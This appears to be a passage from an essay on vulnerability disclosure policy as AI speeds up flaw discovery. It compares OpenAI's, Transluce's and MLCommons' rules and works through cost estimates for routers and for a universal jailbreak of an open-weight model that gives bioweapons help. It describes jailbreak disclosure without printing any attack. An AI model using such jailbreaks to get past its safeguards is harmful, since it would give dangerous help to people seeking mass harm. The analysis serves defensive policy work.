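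The US government has tried to organize some of this sharing through Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse it announced in July 2026 to improve coordination (Schlangen, 2026, *When AI Finds a Software Flaw*). Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said that the government had promised too much, but that the program could help organizations decide what to patch first.

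### Three sets of rules

OpenAI used the PHP experience to propose a plan for critical flaws in widely used software, which Zorz (2026) describes in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*. It has five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. They also use AI models to look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
2. Organizations that need time to prepare, such as distributors and hosting companies, get a head start.
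3. Governments join the response.
4. Maintainers tell more distributors, providers and operators once the plans have settled.
5. After the patch comes out, the group publishes guidance and helps people install it.

Maintainers make the final decision about who hears early. Under the plan, they should consider an organization's role in protecting others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Each participant gets only what its work requires, such as signs of an attack to look for in network logs or a complete working exploit.

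The group would reconsider the schedule if the flaw leaked, attackers used it, a public patch revealed it, or slow repairs increased the danger. OpenAI hasn't set a standard deadline and is asking for advice on how long to keep flaws secret. Having no deadline puts less pressure on slow maintainers than Anthropic's 30- and 45-day limits do, but a fixed one could force publication before 100 distributors were ready.

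OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy*, which covers flaws in its own products, excludes jailbreaks and directs people to other channels. The nonprofit Transluce, which tests AI systems, instead puts the most serious jailbreaks in the same category as software flaws. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* requires a *security vulnerability* to be reproducible, widely regarded as undesirable, meaningfully helpful to malicious people, and technically feasible to fix. This category includes universal jailbreaks and some weaknesses related to cyberattacks or biological weapons. Transluce tells the developer first and generally publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same weakness.

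Transluce treats most other problems, including flattery, manipulation and hate speech, as *behavioral flaws* and decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. This makes sense because secrecy protects users only if publication would help someone attack them. If a chatbot gives dangerous mental health advice, for example, publishing that fact lets users choose another product and helps attackers little.

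The requirement for a feasible fix is hard to apply to universal jailbreaks of open-weight models, because nobody can fix downloaded copies. Transluce handles this with an exception that lets it withhold information likely to do more harm than good, especially when the system can't feasibly be patched. It can also withhold some test prompts to check whether a developer has fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the published examples.

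MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, withholds more. Maple and colleagues published the overall results of their jailbreak tests and named the most effective families of attack, but withheld the exact prompts, reusable templates, code and detailed settings. Authorized auditors and trusted researchers can examine the evidence under controlled conditions. Withholding these details also keeps developers from tuning their models to pass the test.

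Maple and colleagues took their attacks from published research and other existing sources, so attackers could have found many of them already. But publishing a tested collection would save attackers from having to find out which ones work. Withholding it prevents most outsiders from repeating the tests. That is a drawback for a benchmark whose automated judge made many mistakes, and it makes the choice of auditors important.

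### Governments that keep flaws for themselves

A government may want to keep a flaw secret so that it can spy on or disrupt an adversary. The United States decides which flaws to keep secret and which to report through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Daniel and Healey (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the large number of flaws found with AI requires changes to that process.

Suppose a flaw is worth $10,000 a day to an intelligence agency, or $3.65 million a year, and the country's own citizens and companies lose $20 million if a hostile attacker also finds it. Keeping the flaw secret for a year is worthwhile only if the chance of that loss is below about 18%. At the older rediscovery rate of 0.02% a day, the chance that anyone else finds the flaw within the year is 7%, so the agency could justify keeping it. At 2% a day, somebody else will almost certainly find it within the year,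 so the agency should report it if even a fifth of the likely finders are hostile.

Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, raises the possibility of a shortage of exploits rather than a flood. A flood could also lead to a shortage, because patching the newly discovered flaws would leave fewer to find. An agency with a shrinking stock would value each remaining exploit more, so it might resist reporting flaws just when keeping them had become more dangerous.

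Bringing governments into a private response also has risks. OpenAI and its partners told US agencies and international partners about the PHP flaws before the patches came out. Early knowledge could help governments protect important systems, but they could also use it to attack others. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarizes an article that calls for coordinated national and international disclosure while recognizing this tension. Maintainers could reduce the risk by telling governments only shortly before the patch, leaving little time to use the flaw.

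### A flaw in a hosted service

Suppose a customer discovers that an online payroll service exposes employees' bank details, and ten attackers already know. If the customer reports the flaw privately, the company fixes it in two days, so the ten attackers have two days each to exploit it, or 20 attacker-days. If the customer publishes it, the company hurries and fixes it in one day, but 200 attackers learn of it and get 200 attacker-days.

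The customer should tell only the company at first, because the company can protect every customer at once. After the fix, the customer can publish full details at little risk, because no exposed copies of the service remain. Other companies can then check for the same mistake, although the customer should first warn any that are likely to have made it.

If the company ignores the report, publication may do less harm than secrecy. With these numbers, it does if the fix would otherwise take more than 20 days. Even then, the customer could start by announcing only that the service has a serious unfixed flaw. Employers could then remove their data, and the company would come under pressure, but attackers would also know to look for a flaw in the service.

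### Devices that will never get an update

Now suppose the flaw is in 100,000 old home routers whose manufacturer has gone out of business. As in the earlier router example, owners replace them after an average of five years, and a few attackers compromise 0.1% of the exposed routers each day.

A researcher could stay silent, publish a list of the affected models with a warning, or publish working code as well. Suppose either kind of publication leads owners to replace their routers after an average of one year. Suppose also that the list doubles the attack rate to 0.2% a day by giving attackers a hint, and that working code raises it to 2% a day. The formula from the patch race gives these results.

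| What the researcher does | Routers eventually compromised |
|---|---|
| Stays silent | 65% |
| Publishes the list of models | 42% |
| Publishes the list and working code | 88% |

Publishing the list is the best choice here, preferably with instructions for owners and internet providers on how to limit the danger. Nobody will write a patch, so there is no reason to wait 90 days for one.

The answer depends most on whether owners respond. If they ignore the warning and keep their routers for five years, publishing the list raises the total from 65% to 78%, and not publishing it would have been better. The list doubles the attack rate, so it helps only if owners replace their routers more than twice as fast as before.

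If working code is already circulating and attackers compromise 2% of the routers a day, staying silent lets them compromise 97% in total. Publishing everything reduces the total to 88% if it leads owners to replace their routers sooner. Defenders can also use the code to find exposed devices.

The attackers' goals also matter. Once nearly all the routers are infected, botnet operators would mostly take them from one another, but spies can share a router, so the harm would keep growing.

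OpenAI has asked whether operators or governments should be allowed to use a flaw to patch machines they own or are authorized to manage but can no longer log in to. This could get some abandoned devices fixed. It wouldn't help with most home routers unless their owners authorized someone to patch them.

### A universal jailbreak of an open-weight model

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets a powerful open-weight model to give useful help with biological weapons. Waiting 60 days before publishing the prompt wouldn't make downloaded copies any safer.

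The researcher should give the full details privately to the developer and to companies that host the current model. The developer can use them to train its next model, and the hosts can add filters. The public can learn that the model's safeguards are unreliable and how the researcher tested them. Organizations can then avoid relying on those safeguards, and independent auditors can check the result, without the researcher publishing the jailbreak prompt.

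Crowding among attackers gives no protection against people who want to cause mass harm. Suppose publication reaches 20 people who want to carry out an attack and couldn't get past the safeguards on their own. If the model's help gives each of them an additional one-in-10,000 chance of killing 10,000 people, publication adds 20 expected deaths.

If those 20 people could easily download an equally capable version without safeguards, the answer would be reversed, because the prompt would add almost nothing to the danger and publishing it could help researchers study why the safeguards failed. The researcher would need to check that the altered version is as capable as the original, since many of the thousands of "uncensored" models online may be much weaker.

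The researcher should also test whether the jailbreak works on hosted models. If it does, the researcher should tell those models' developers quickly, because they can still block it. Even after they block it, the researcher shouldn't publish the prompt if it gives dangerous new help to people who have the open-weight model.
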